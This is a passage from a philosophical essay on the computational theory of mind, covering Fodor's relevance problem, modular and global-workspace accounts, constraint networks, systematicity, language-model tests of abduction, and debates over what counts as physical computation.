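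Clarke points out that Cosmides and Tooby never said the mind was entirely modular, and he accepts that there is probably a place where, to some degree, "it all comes together". Otherwise, he says, there would be no abductive inference. This is close to Fodor's conclusion, although Clarke thinks much less of our thinking depends on this place.

### Modules that compete

In Sperber's reply to Fodor, no higher process has to work out which facts are relevant. Suppose you wake up and see that the street is wet. You would normally infer that it has been raining, but the council washes the street on the first of each month. If you remember this and know that today is the first, you won't draw that inference. Sperber proposes that many modules are ready to act at any moment, but the mind doesn't have the resources for all of them to finish. When you have both the wet street and the date in mind,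 the fact about street-washing becomes salient, and the process that uses it gets the resources.

*Modularity and Relevance* (Sperber, 2005) argues against Fodor's view that modules operate automatically, because the amount of computation would explode if every module processed every input it could accept. Sperber also suggests that some innate modules are learning systems that produce further modules, which could deal with subjects the mind did not evolve to handle. Reading is too recent to have evolved, yet practised readers use the same small area of the brain for it, apparently because learning has adapted an area that already recognised objects.

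Sperber calls salience a crude factor, and he claims only that Fodor has not ruled out this line of research. His example is easy, since the fact about street-washing mentions both the street and the date. His account also poses a problem for defenders of the computational theory, because each module computes, but the sharing of resources that makes the whole mind sensitive to context need not be computation. Fodor could accept this, because he denied only that classical computation explains all of thinking.

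The anthropologist Clark Barrett proposed a different arrangement in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity* (2005). An enzyme in a cell acts only on molecules that fit it, and nothing has to deliver those molecules to it. Barrett suggests that mental modules work the same way on a shared, unsorted pool of information. Each module acts on whatever fits it and returns the result to the pool, sometimes with a tag that affects what other modules do.

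In the ladder case, the pool might contain the neighbour's promise and the fact that he has taken the ladder. One module fits pairs of this kind and tags them EXCHANGE. The cheat detector fits anything with that tag and adds a question about the gate. No general system decides which module gets which information, so the regress does not begin. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) accepts that the model avoids the regress, but "only at a high cost". One difficulty is that each module needs inputs with a recognisable form, and exchanges may have no form in common. Barrett's model explains how information could reach the right module if its form marks it as suitable, but not what that form is.

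### Broadcasting the winner

If many modules respond to the pool at once, the mind needs some way of acting on one response before another. Shanahan and Baars (2005) offer one in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*. They begin with Dennett's story about robots that must remove an object from a room where a bomb is about to explode. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the first robot pulls out both. The second works out every consequence of moving the wagon. It has proved that the walls would not change colour, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels would turn, when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, is still listing them when the bomb goes off. Shanahan and Baars reply that the design is absurd, because a single process goes through a long list one item at a time.

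In Shanahan and Baars's model, many specialist processes work simultaneously and unconsciously. They compete for a workspace that can hold very little at once, and the brain broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. The specialists respond, and the competition begins again. Baars had proposed this arrangement as a theory of consciousness, in which people are conscious of whatever the brain is broadcasting. Shanahan and Baars give the example of an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A person does not have to check whether it looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on, because a process that responds to elephant shapes is already active and wins the competition.

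They support the proposal with computer models of analogy. One of these, MAC/FAC, compares a new problem with all the stored stories at once. A quick first stage checks roughly which concepts each story shares with the problem, and a slower second stage checks whether the parts of the few best candidates correspond to parts of the problem. With enough parallel processors, the time this takes does not grow with the number of stories.

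The same model may explain why so few students applied the general's idea of dividing his army to the tumour problem. A story about roads and soldiers shares few concepts with a medical problem, so it would usually fail at the first stage. A hint would let a student go straight to the second stage. The model does not by itself predict which students will succeed without a hint.

The workspace can also search in several steps. A puddle shares no concepts with the complaint about the plumber, so the specialist that stores the complaint would not respond to the puddle. But the puddle might prompt the thought that water can come from the flat above, and once the brain has broadcast that thought, the specialist can match it to the complaint. An ordinary index of beliefs could also follow this kind of chain, but in the workspace nothing has to plan it.

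The competition still needs a standard of relevance. In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance and a central mechanism could choose the highest rating. They do not say how a process should determine its rating. Rivers (2018), in *Can Global Workspace Theory Solve the Frame Problem?*, argues that the theory fails because it offers speed, wide access to information and a way of combining it, but not the norms a system would need to recognise what is relevant.

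Rivers is right that the theory lacks a standard of relevance, but her verdict is too harsh if the question is how a mind could avoid examining its beliefs one at a time, because the workspace gives a believable answer. It leaves the rest of the problem to the specialists' ratings, and a rating based on shared concepts or past usefulness would often be good enough. But for an unfamiliar question, the rating would have to reflect what the belief contributes to an explanation, and the theory does not say how a specialist with a limited store could judge that.

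### What defenders now mean by a module

Defenders of massive modularity have gradually weakened their definition of a module. Carruthers's 2006 book, the fullest defence, gives up encapsulation in Fodor's sense. It requires only that a module lack access to some of the information held elsewhere, and by the end requires little more than that damage can affect the module separately and that other systems cannot monitor its inner workings. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, treat modules as mechanisms with specialised functions. These weaker definitions make the thesis easier to defend, but it no longer answers Fodor, because a mechanism that specialises in explaining household leaks may still have to find one relevant remark among a million beliefs.

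The evidence is thin even for specialised reasoning modules. Some researchers report brain damage that impairs reasoning about social exchange, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such patients have other social difficulties too. People who do well on one kind of reasoning also tend to do well on others, which suggests a shared general ability. Defenders can reply that modules share parts, but a mind whose modules share many parts is harder to distinguish from a general-purpose one.

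Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that supporters and critics of modularity mean different things by the term. Supporters mean that the mind has specialised functions, while critics following Fodor mean that parts of it are closed to information from the rest. Egeland (2024) replied that the disagreement is real, because most supporters also hold that modules are restricted to particular subjects, and some critics dispute this. Experiments can help show how much of the mind is restricted in this way. But the restriction would not by itself explain how people find relevant beliefs, because a relevant belief sometimes belongs to another subject.

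## Networks and the record of artificial intelligence

Fodor remarked that "nobody has the slightest idea" what sort of system could manage abduction. Pinker's candidate is the constraint-satisfaction network, a set of simple units that adjust to one another until they reach a stable state. He illustrates it with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube. Every line in the drawing is ambiguous, but people see the whole cube facing one way or the other, not half of it facing each way. Each unit in a network responds only to the units linked to it, yet the result can be coherent as a whole. If beliefs worked like this, a person could find a good explanation of a wet floor without any process that surveys everything they know.

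### How a network settles

Pinker takes his example from the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. Each unit stands for a reading of one part of the drawing, such as "corner A is closer than corner B" or "corner G is hidden". The units are linked so that those whose readings fit together in one solid object raise each other's activity, while those whose readings conflict lower it. Once a few units are active, activity spreads until all the active units fit the same cube.

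Pinker compares this to a soap film on a bent wire. Each molecule pulls only on its neighbours, but the film as a whole shrinks towards the smallest area the wire allows. He points out that the film on its frame closely resembles Quine's description of human knowledge as a fabric, or a field of force, that meets experience only along its edges.

Units in a network can also stand for beliefs. Fodor doubted that a classical computer could work out that metals need not be solid. In Pinker's account, the thought that mercury is liquid activates the thought that water is liquid, because the two overlap, and with it the belief that water is liquid only at some temperatures. Activity then passes back to mercury, and the person concludes that whether a metal is solid depends on its temperature. Reaching the belief about water takes one step, however many other beliefs the person has.

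Such a system need not imitate the brain. In 1975 David Waltz published a program that interpreted drawings of blocks. For each corner in a drawing, it listed the arrangements of edges that could produce that corner, then crossed out any that matched nothing at a neighbouring corner. Crossing out one often ruled out others, and the program frequently ended with a single interpretation of the whole scene. The entries were symbols, and the program compared them by their form. Local classical operations can therefore produce a coherent whole, at least when someone has listed the possibilities beforehand.

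### Choosing between two leaks

A network can settle on an explanation that is not the best, just as a soap film can come to rest in a shape that does not have the smallest area. A network with only two hypotheses can illustrate how this happens.

Suppose you find a puddle on the kitchen floor and a damp patch on the ceiling. Hypothesis A is that a pipe upstairs is leaking, which would explain both. Hypothesis B is that the dishwasher is leaking, which would explain only the puddle. In a scoring scheme like Thagard and Verbeurgt's, an accepted hypothesis earns 1 point for each fact it explains. Two separate leaks on one day are unlikely, so accepting exactly one of the hypotheses earns another 3 points. The network always accepts the facts, because they are not in doubt.

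You then notice that the water is soapy and that the cupboard beside the dishwasher is wet inside. Only B explains these facts.

| Hypotheses accepted | Score with two facts | Score with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| B alone | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Both | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Each hypothesis has one unit, which is on when the network accepts the hypothesis and off otherwise. Units change one at a time, and only when the change would raise the score. Whether a change raises the score depends only on the neighbouring units. With two facts and B off, turning A on gains 5 points, 2 for the facts and 3 for having exactly one hypothesis. With B on, turning A on gains the 2 points but loses the 3, so A stays off. If both units start off and the one with more to gain changes first, the network settles on A, which is the best answer.

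The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 that a network of this kind always reaches a state where it stops changing. Every change raises the score, so the network can never return to a state it has left, and it has only finitely many states.

After the two new facts arrive, the best answer is B alone, which scores 6. But the network already has A on, which scores 5. To reach B alone, it must turn B on and turn A off. Turning B on first leaves the score at 5, and turning A off first drops it to 0. Neither step raises the score, so the network stays with A alone.

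The network could easily escape this trap if units could also make changes that leave the score the same. It could turn B on, then turn A off, leaving B alone. Raising the reward for exactly one hypothesis from 3 to 4 prevents this, because the scores become 6 for A alone, 5 for both and 7 for B alone, so turning B on first would lower the score. Engineers deal with this by letting units make some changes that lower the score, often at first and less often over time. With two hypotheses, that soon finds B. For large networks, nobody has a schedule for these changes that is both fast and certain to end in the best state, as one would expect given the proof that finding the most coherent view is NP-hard.

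Getting stuck may count in the model's favour, since people also hold on to explanations after the evidence has turned against them. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon found evidence of similar settling in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). Their participants rated arguments, judged a legal dispute involving the same arguments, and then rated them again. The second ratings had shifted to fit each person's verdict. In a constraint network, activity runs both ways along a link, so a conclusion strengthens the reasons for it, whereas in a proof support runs only from premises to conclusion.

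The network answers one of Fodor's worries, because its final state depends on how the hypotheses and facts fit together even though each unit uses only local information. It does much less about relevance, because I drew the links by hand before the network started. The same is true of the best-known program of this type, Paul Thagard's ECHO. It reproduced the chemist Antoine Lavoisier's preference for oxygen over phlogiston, but Thagard himself had entered which statements explained which. A network that had to connect the puddle with the neighbour's plumber would need links between them, and someone or something would have to supply those links.

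Links between pairs also miss some conflicts, such as the one among David Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway, any two of which are consistent. A designer could add a unit for the combination of all three, but would first have to notice the conflict.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor had a more general objection to networks. According to Pinker, he called connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of neuron-like units, "simply hopeless". He and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they asked how a network could explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

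Fodor and Pylyshyn used inference to illustrate the difficulty. In a classical machine, the symbol for "P and Q" contains the symbol for P, and one rule copies out the first part of any such symbol. In a simple network, one unit stands for "P and Q" and another for P, and a link makes the first activate the second. The labels help the reader but have no effect on how the network runs. Leaving out a link could produce a network that infers P from "P and Q" but not R from "R and S". Human reasoners do not seem to have such gaps.

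A defender of networks can reply that some networks have structured representations and operations that respond to that structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network is a way of building a classical machine. It would be related to the theory of thinking as circuits are to a computer program, and psychologists could describe the thinking without mentioning the network. On their view, connectionism is therefore either wrong about thought or, at best, an account of how the brain carries out classical computation.

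The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies. Some philosophers think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is, especially in animals. Others deny that the two options are exhaustive, and in 1990 David Chalmers offered a demonstration. He trained one network to compress simple sentences into fixed lists of numbers, and another to turn the list for an active sentence into the list for its passive version. The second network succeeded with sentences it had not been trained on, and it never unpacked the list into words. That same year, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin criticised a related proposal by Paul Smolensky, who also represented sentences as lists of numbers. They argued that the words are not really present in such a list and so cannot cause anything, whereas the classical symbol JOHN LOVES MARY always contains the symbol JOHN.

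Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later tested how networks handle new combinations of words in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained networks to turn commands such as "run twice" into sequences of actions, but taught them "jump" only by itself. When tested on commands such as "jump twice", the best network got about 1 per cent right. A child who knew the words would have managed, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts about the networks of the time look well founded.

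In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni instead trained a network on a long series of small invented languages, each with its own vocabulary and rules, so that it had to work out new combinations every time. They then gave people and the network the same unfamiliar nonsense words with a few examples. Both answered correctly about four times in five and made similar mistakes.

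This shows that a network can acquire much of the systematic behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought beyond it. It does not quite meet their demand for an explanation of why every thinker is systematic, because Lake and Baroni's first networks were not systematic. Lake and Baroni would have to answer that human experience trains the brain in roughly the way the invented languages trained the network. The successful network's behaviour alone cannot establish whether it contains anything like classical symbols.

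Pinker agrees with Fodor about the simplest networks. But he points to hybrids, which combine structured symbols with the ability to retrieve memories by their content, and complains that Fodor never showed that such hybrids were impossible.

### Forty years of failure as evidence

Fodor also had an argument from experience, which does not depend on his argument from simplicity. In the introduction to his 2000 book, he wrote that forty years of research had yielded "interpretable indications of the scope and limits" of CTM. Computational theories had done well with grammar and early vision, and badly with ordinary thinking. He thought the best explanation was that CTM is true of grammar and early vision but false of ordinary thinking. Times Higher Education reports that he called classical AI's failure to simulate everyday common sense "scandalous".

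In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements that a program could reason with. His team eventually entered tens of millions of statements, but Cyc never came close to the common sense of an ordinary adult. It may be the fairest test yet of the idea that common sense consists of a large store of sentences and general rules for using them.

But Fodor's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as its advantage over other explanations. One alternative is that the programs of the time failed because they had too little knowledge and computing power. The record on vision supports this. Fodor held that perception is the work of modules, where CTM should succeed, yet in 2000 no program could reliably recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph. In 2012 a network called AlexNet entered a contest in which programs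 had five guesses at the main object in each picture. Its guesses were all wrong about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the next best entry. AlexNet was an old kind of network trained with more data and faster chips, and the same combination later transformed work on language. Computers had been failing at perception as well as common sense, so it is doubtful that Fodor's distinction between modules and the rest of the mind explained the failures. A defender could reply that Fodor was discussing psychological theories of vision, not engineering, but then he should not have cited AI's troubles with common sense either.

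Others use the record as evidence that cognition is computation. Carruthers says that the successes of computational psychology give this idea inductive support, and Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, count the success of AI among their main reasons for believing it.

Fodor had an answer to that. In 1991 he said that AI stands to psychology as Disneyland stands to physics, a remark that Green (1996) examines and largely endorses. A theme park can produce a convincing earthquake, but a geologist would not go there to find out what causes earthquakes. AI's failures could still tell us something about people even if its successes do not. If no classical program could do what people do, then people could not be classical programs, whether or not any existing program resembles a person. A single classical program that succeeded would defeat that argument but,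 as Fodor's remark implies, would not show that people work as the program does.

### How a language model uses what it knows

Fodor (2005), in *What We Still Don't Know About Cognition*, suggested that psychology might need a new notion of computation, as different from Turing's as Turing's was from associationism. Associationism was the older view that thinking consists of links between ideas, which form when the ideas repeatedly occur together. The machines that have since done best at open-ended questions use Turing's notion unchanged, in that they run on ordinary digital computers, and their way of learning draws more on associationism than on anything Fodor recommended.

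A language model is a neural network whose basic training consists of predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a vast quantity of text. Most are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model turns each word into a list of numbers. At each of many layers, it compares every word with every earlier word, gives each pair a weight, and uses the weights to mix the earlier words' numbers into the later word's. Training determines which pairs get large weights. If a story mentions a plumber and later a puddle, the plumber can affect how the model continues the story, even if thousands of words separate the two.

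The model therefore compares everything with everything within the text it is processing, which Fodor thought would take more computation than any thinker could manage. A passage of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs of words, and one of 100,000 words has about 5 billion. Computer chips can do this because they process many pairs at the same time.

The model's knowledge from training is in a different form. Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion learned numbers and uses all of them to produce each word, rather than searching a list of beliefs. A language model does something close to processing everything it knows at once, which Fodor thought implausible for a computer.

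### Tests of common sense and relevance

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that uses pairs of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", grammar does not show what "it" refers to, and the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase if "big" becomes "small". By 2019 language models were getting more than 90 per cent of such sentences right, as Vid Kocijan and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023).

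Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues tested abduction itself in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2020). In one example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and later comes home to a mess, and the task is to pick the more plausible account of what happened in between, such as a burglary. Their best model chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time, and people did so 91.4 per cent of the time. In 2021 the model Unicorn reached 87.3 per cent.

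Both tests offer a choice between two answers and supply the relevant facts, but Fodor's problem was how a thinker finds those facts among many others. One way to study that is to add irrelevant facts. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues inserted an unnecessary sentence into school arithmetic problems, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used additions that seemed more relevant. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Such additions lowered the accuracy of the weakest model by about 65 percentage points, and that of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, by about 17.

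Even plainly irrelevant text can distract a model. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding to a mathematics problem the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The models they tested included DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released that January. People also make mistakes when a problem contains surplus numbers, but few would get an equation wrong because of an unrelated remark.

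The closest test to the neighbour's plumber is *NoLiMa* (2025), by Ali Modarressi and colleagues. It hides one useful sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares almost no words with it. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. The opera house is in Dresden, but the text does not say so. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly when the text was about 1,000 words long, and 69.7 per cent when it was about 32,000. At the longer length, ten of the twelve models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

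So the models could make the connection but often failed to find it among many other sentences, much as most of Gick and Holyoak's students could use the general's story but did not think of it. All these systems date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The figures therefore illustrate how such systems can fail to pick out what is relevant, but they do not establish a limit on what such systems can do.

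*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gave 13 models a written version of the frame problem five times each and scored the answers on criteria such as how well they filtered information. Several commercial models scored consistently high. This is weak evidence that they can solve the frame problem, because whoever writes the prompt has already picked out what matters, and the models' training text includes many discussions of Dennett's robots. It is also much easier to explain why the colour of the walls is irrelevant than to ignore it while trying to save something from a bomb, as the robots had to.

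Computer programming gives better evidence, since a fault may lie in any of thousands of files and nobody has marked the right one. A programmer who sees a failure has to guess at its cause and look for signs of it elsewhere, which is abduction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports how long skilled people took on software and reasoning tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The length was about an hour in March 2025 and nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that November, and later models have gone further. A system that regularly lost track of what was relevant could not finish work of that length.

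### Do language models reason to explanations?

But good results may not come from abduction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model's answers merely look abductive. A model that reads "smoke" often writes "fire" because the two words frequently occur together. It succeeds like a student who has seen many worked solutions and fits new problems to the same pattern.

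The argument has some force against tests that use familiar material. It has less force when applied to Fodor's question of how any mechanical process could arrive at sensible explanations. A process that did so by exploiting patterns in word use would answer that question, provided it also worked on new patterns. Tests with invented material are therefore the most useful.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a small instance of a model using a stored fact that nobody had marked as relevant. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the names of fictitious chatbots and descriptions of how each behaves, without any examples of their conversation. Later they showed it replies typical of one chatbot and asked who had produced them. GPT-4o correctly named at least one of the chatbots. The question did not contain the facts it needed, so it must have drawn on what it had learned earlier. The result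 is modest, since the other chatbots were harder to identify.

*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tests models on simplicity, Fodor's favourite example of a global property. Models had to explain observations about an invented world, and were scored on whether their hypotheses were correct and whether they were the simplest available. For example, if three creatures are all gorps and all cold, "gorps are cold" explains this with one assumption, while a separate assumption about each creature takes three. The models managed in simple worlds, but in more complicated ones they often produced hypotheses that were wrong or needlessly elaborate. Extra examples and training in reasoning did not eliminate these errors. People might also do badly in such worlds, so the test would have been more informative if it had included them.

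*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well language models handle abduction and deduction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained abduction with beans. If all the beans in a bag are white, and the beans on the table are white, one may guess that they came from the bag, which is reasonable but not a valid deduction. After seeing some worked examples, Llama-3-70B got 75.46 per cent of the abduction problems right and 84.72 per cent of the deduction problems. The researchers had expected models to do better at abduction, because it is closer to everyday thinking. When they marked the abduction answers by the rules of deduction, scores overall rose by about ten points, so the models were apparently applying deductive standards where the task called for a good guess. The researchers suspect that training text contains fewer abductive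 problems. Like people, the models also tended to favour conclusions that were believable regardless of the argument.

### Computation, classical computation and people

A Turing machine could reproduce every operation in a language model, given enough time and tape. Any success these models have with abduction is therefore achieved by computation, and at a speed people find convenient. Their mistakes do not change this, since people also make mistakes and Fodor's argument did not assume, or should not have assumed, that either was perfect. As of late 2026, the forty years of failure he cited no longer support the view that computation cannot perform abduction.

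Classical computation is a narrower notion. The chips that run a language model manipulate symbols, but those symbols are numerals that stand for connection strengths, and none of them means "plumber". In the classical theory, the symbols that the rules operate on are the thinker's thoughts. A language model would support the classical theory only if the trained network contained structured representations of puddles and plumbers and operated on them by their form.

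A network that reasons systematically and is good at abduction would contradict one of Fodor's two arguments. If it is a classical machine underneath, as he and Pylyshyn held any systematic reasoner must be, then classical machines can do abduction, contrary to the 2000 book. If it is not, then systematic thought does not require a classical machine, contrary to the 1988 paper. Fodor could reply that the models' thinking is not systematic or that their abduction is not genuine. The mistakes about kiwis and cats give this reply some support, but each improvement in performance makes it harder to maintain.

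Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are structured symbols, each of which affects what follows, and they resemble Fodor's sentences in the head. But a network chooses each step, and the computation that produces the answer need not take place in the written steps. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a model could learn to solve some problems by writing a row of meaningless dots before answering, though it failed when it had to answer immediately.

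In *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that the problems on which reasoning models write the most before answering tend to be the ones that take people longest. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar match for abduction. These findings show that the same problems tend to be hard for both, but not that people and models solve them in the same way, since a problem with more parts will take longer by almost any method.

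People and language models also seem to differ in how their reasoning relates to language. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed brain research in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024). Some people with severe damage to the language areas can still solve arithmetic and logic problems, and those areas are largely inactive when healthy people reason. A language model has no such separation built in, because it acquires whatever reasoning ability it has by learning to produce text. The finding about people fits Fodor's view that Mentalese is not English.

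The amount of experience differs even more. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion words and parts of words. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 80 years would meet about 1.5 billion, a ten-thousandth as many. So much text may include something close to almost any situation a tester can think of, including many stories about leaking pipes and absent plumbers. A person who connects the neighbour's complaint with the puddle may never have met a similar case. A theory of human thinking has to explain how people do this on so little evidence, and the success of language models does not yet provide that explanation.

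## Being a computer and being modelled on a computer

A computer can simulate a pocket calculator, which computes, and the weather, which does not. A good computational model of something therefore does not show whether the thing itself computes.

People writing about the brain often conflate being a computer with being modelled on one. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, quotes the introduction to a 2006 issue of *Science* on computational neuroscience. The introduction first describes the field as the use of mathematical models and computer simulations to study the nervous system, then refers to the computations of single neurons. Astrophysicists use the same methods to study galaxies without saying that galaxies compute, so the claim that neurons compute needs its own evidence.

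### Fitting a rule and following one

Kepler found that the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A planet's motion fits this rule, but nobody thinks the planet uses it to work out where to go next. A person doing long division knows the steps, tries to carry them out, and may notice that she has missed one. A calculator knows no rules, but its engineers designed it so that its display would agree with the rules of arithmetic.

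Being a computer differs from being modelled on one in where the mistake lies when something goes wrong. When astronomers got the orbit of Uranus wrong, the mistake was in their calculations, not in the planet's motion. If a calculator shows 13 for 7 + 5, the calculator itself is wrong, because the rule for addition sets the standard for what it should show.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle holds that only people can follow rules. On his view, a person doing long division follows the rules because she consciously goes through them, while a machine only behaves as if it were following them. He compares asking how the visual system computes an object's distance with asking how a nail computes how far to go into a board. A formula could give the nail's depth, but the nail does not use the formula. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate the brain, just as it could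 simulate the stock market. He notes that the machine he was typing on simulated a typewriter, yet nobody thinks typewriters run word-processing programs.

If Searle is right about rules, then unconscious computation is impossible and CTM cannot be true. But his standard is much stricter than Fodor's. By Fodor's, a system can follow a rule because of the way it works, as the calculator does. Defenders of CTM need this weaker kind of rule-following, and they have to explain how it differs from merely fitting a rule, as a planet's motion does.

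### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining a system such as a cash register at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and Marr explained why with the rules of fair shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, only addition satisfies these rules.

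The next level covers how the system represents the numbers, for example in decimal or binary, and the procedure (or algorithm) it uses, such as adding column by column and carrying. The last level is the physical material, such as gears or chips.

Two systems can do the same sum by different procedures. In *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972), Guy Groen and John Parkman timed people adding two small numbers. Six- and seven-year-olds took about 0.4 seconds longer for each unit in the smaller number, as they would if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only about 0.02 seconds longer per unit, which is too fast for counting, and Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually recall the answer.

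A program that always gives the right sum matches the answers of both the children and the adults, but it cannot be using both groups' procedures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor called a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers, and strongly equivalent if it also reaches them by the same process.

A model at the computational level describes what task the mind performs and why, but leaves open how the mind performs it. Claims about how the mind works start at the level of the procedure. CTM is a claim at that level, since it holds that the steps of thinking are operations on mental sentences.

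A procedure that would produce the right behaviour may not be the one a person uses. The encyclopedia's analogy is an atomic bomb, which would have been enough to kill President Kennedy but does not explain his death. Critics of Marr therefore also require the steps of the procedure to correspond to causes in the brain.

### Could a wall run a program?

Searle and Putnam argued that it is far too easy for a physical system to count as running a program. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Putnam offered a proof in 1988, which Chalmers (1996) criticizes step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

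Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. We can label all the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and all the others B. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the machine does. The same method works for any machine that goes through a fixed series of states, since we can give each new state of the rock whatever label we need. If this were enough for running a program, the claim that the brain runs one would be uninformative, because it would be true of the rock too.

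The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that someone has to choose the labels after the event. To describe the wall as multiplying 4,817 by 2,093, we have to know that the answer is 10,081,981 before we can decide which state of the wall to call the answer, so we, rather than the wall, have done the multiplication. We use a calculator to get an answer we do not already know.

Chalmers objects that a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. A machine running the alternating program will go to state B whenever it is in state A. The rock did so that day, but if a cloud had passed over, it might have gone into a state with no label. Programs also contain instructions that a particular run never uses. A calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers would give the right sum for any of ten thousand trillion pairs, while labels for a single stretch of the rock's history cover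 only one pair.

Chalmers concedes that some objects could meet this stricter condition fairly easily. If one part of an object reliably goes through a series of states, like a clock, and another part stays wherever someone sets it, like a dial, the object runs every program of the kind Putnam considered, which take no input. Chalmers replies that such programs are too simple to describe a mind, which responds differently to different inputs.

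Allowing inputs does not fully solve the problem. A program might work out whether each number it receives is prime and then display 0 in every case. On the ordinary definition, a device that just displays 0 would also be running this program if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs. Chalmers therefore turns to programs whose states have many parts, like the squares of Turing's tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects have the right structure for a complex program.

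Bishop (2002) replies in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited period, every open physical system still goes through the same series of states as a given program does when run. This is true, but a film of a chess game also shows a series of moves, and it could not respond if White moved differently. Anyone explaining how a person thinks has to explain what she would have concluded from other evidence. Bishop's point has more force for consciousness, because it is odd to suppose that what a person feels now depends on abilities she is not using.

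Searle expected that a stricter definition could exclude the wall, but he thought a deeper problem would remain. He argued that being a symbol, unlike having mass, is not a physical feature. An object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it functions as a chair only for someone who uses it as one. He thought that, in the same way, a pattern in the brain is a computation only for someone who interprets it as one.

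Chalmers's conditions partly answer this, because whether one state would cause another does not depend on anyone's interpretation. But they do not separate calculators from hurricanes, which also have parts that affect one another in regular ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) reports that Chalmers accepts that every physical system performs some computation. It is still informative to say which computation the brain performs, since rocks do not perform the same one. But anyone who thinks that hurricanes do not compute needs a further condition.

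### Functions or representations

Gualtiero Piccinini looks for that condition in the notion of a function. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly from its own internal states, according to a general rule that applies to all the relevant strings. A string is a series of separate items, such as digits.

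In later versions of the account, the rule depends only on certain differences between parts of the input, not on what the input is made of, so an adding machine can use cogs, water or electric currents. The account also explains how a calculator can make a mistake, since it can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Mistakes are harder to explain with a theory that mentions only causes, because a faulty calculator's behaviour also has causes and perfectly fits some other rule.

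Searle would say that functions of this sort depend on a user. But he also says that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone describes them that way, so some functions do not need a user. He distinguishes the two cases because a pump has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas one could in principle build a computer out of trained pigeons. This difference doesn't show that the computer's function depends on a user, because whether the pigeons would peck in the required pattern for every possible input is as much a matter of fact as whether a heart pumps.

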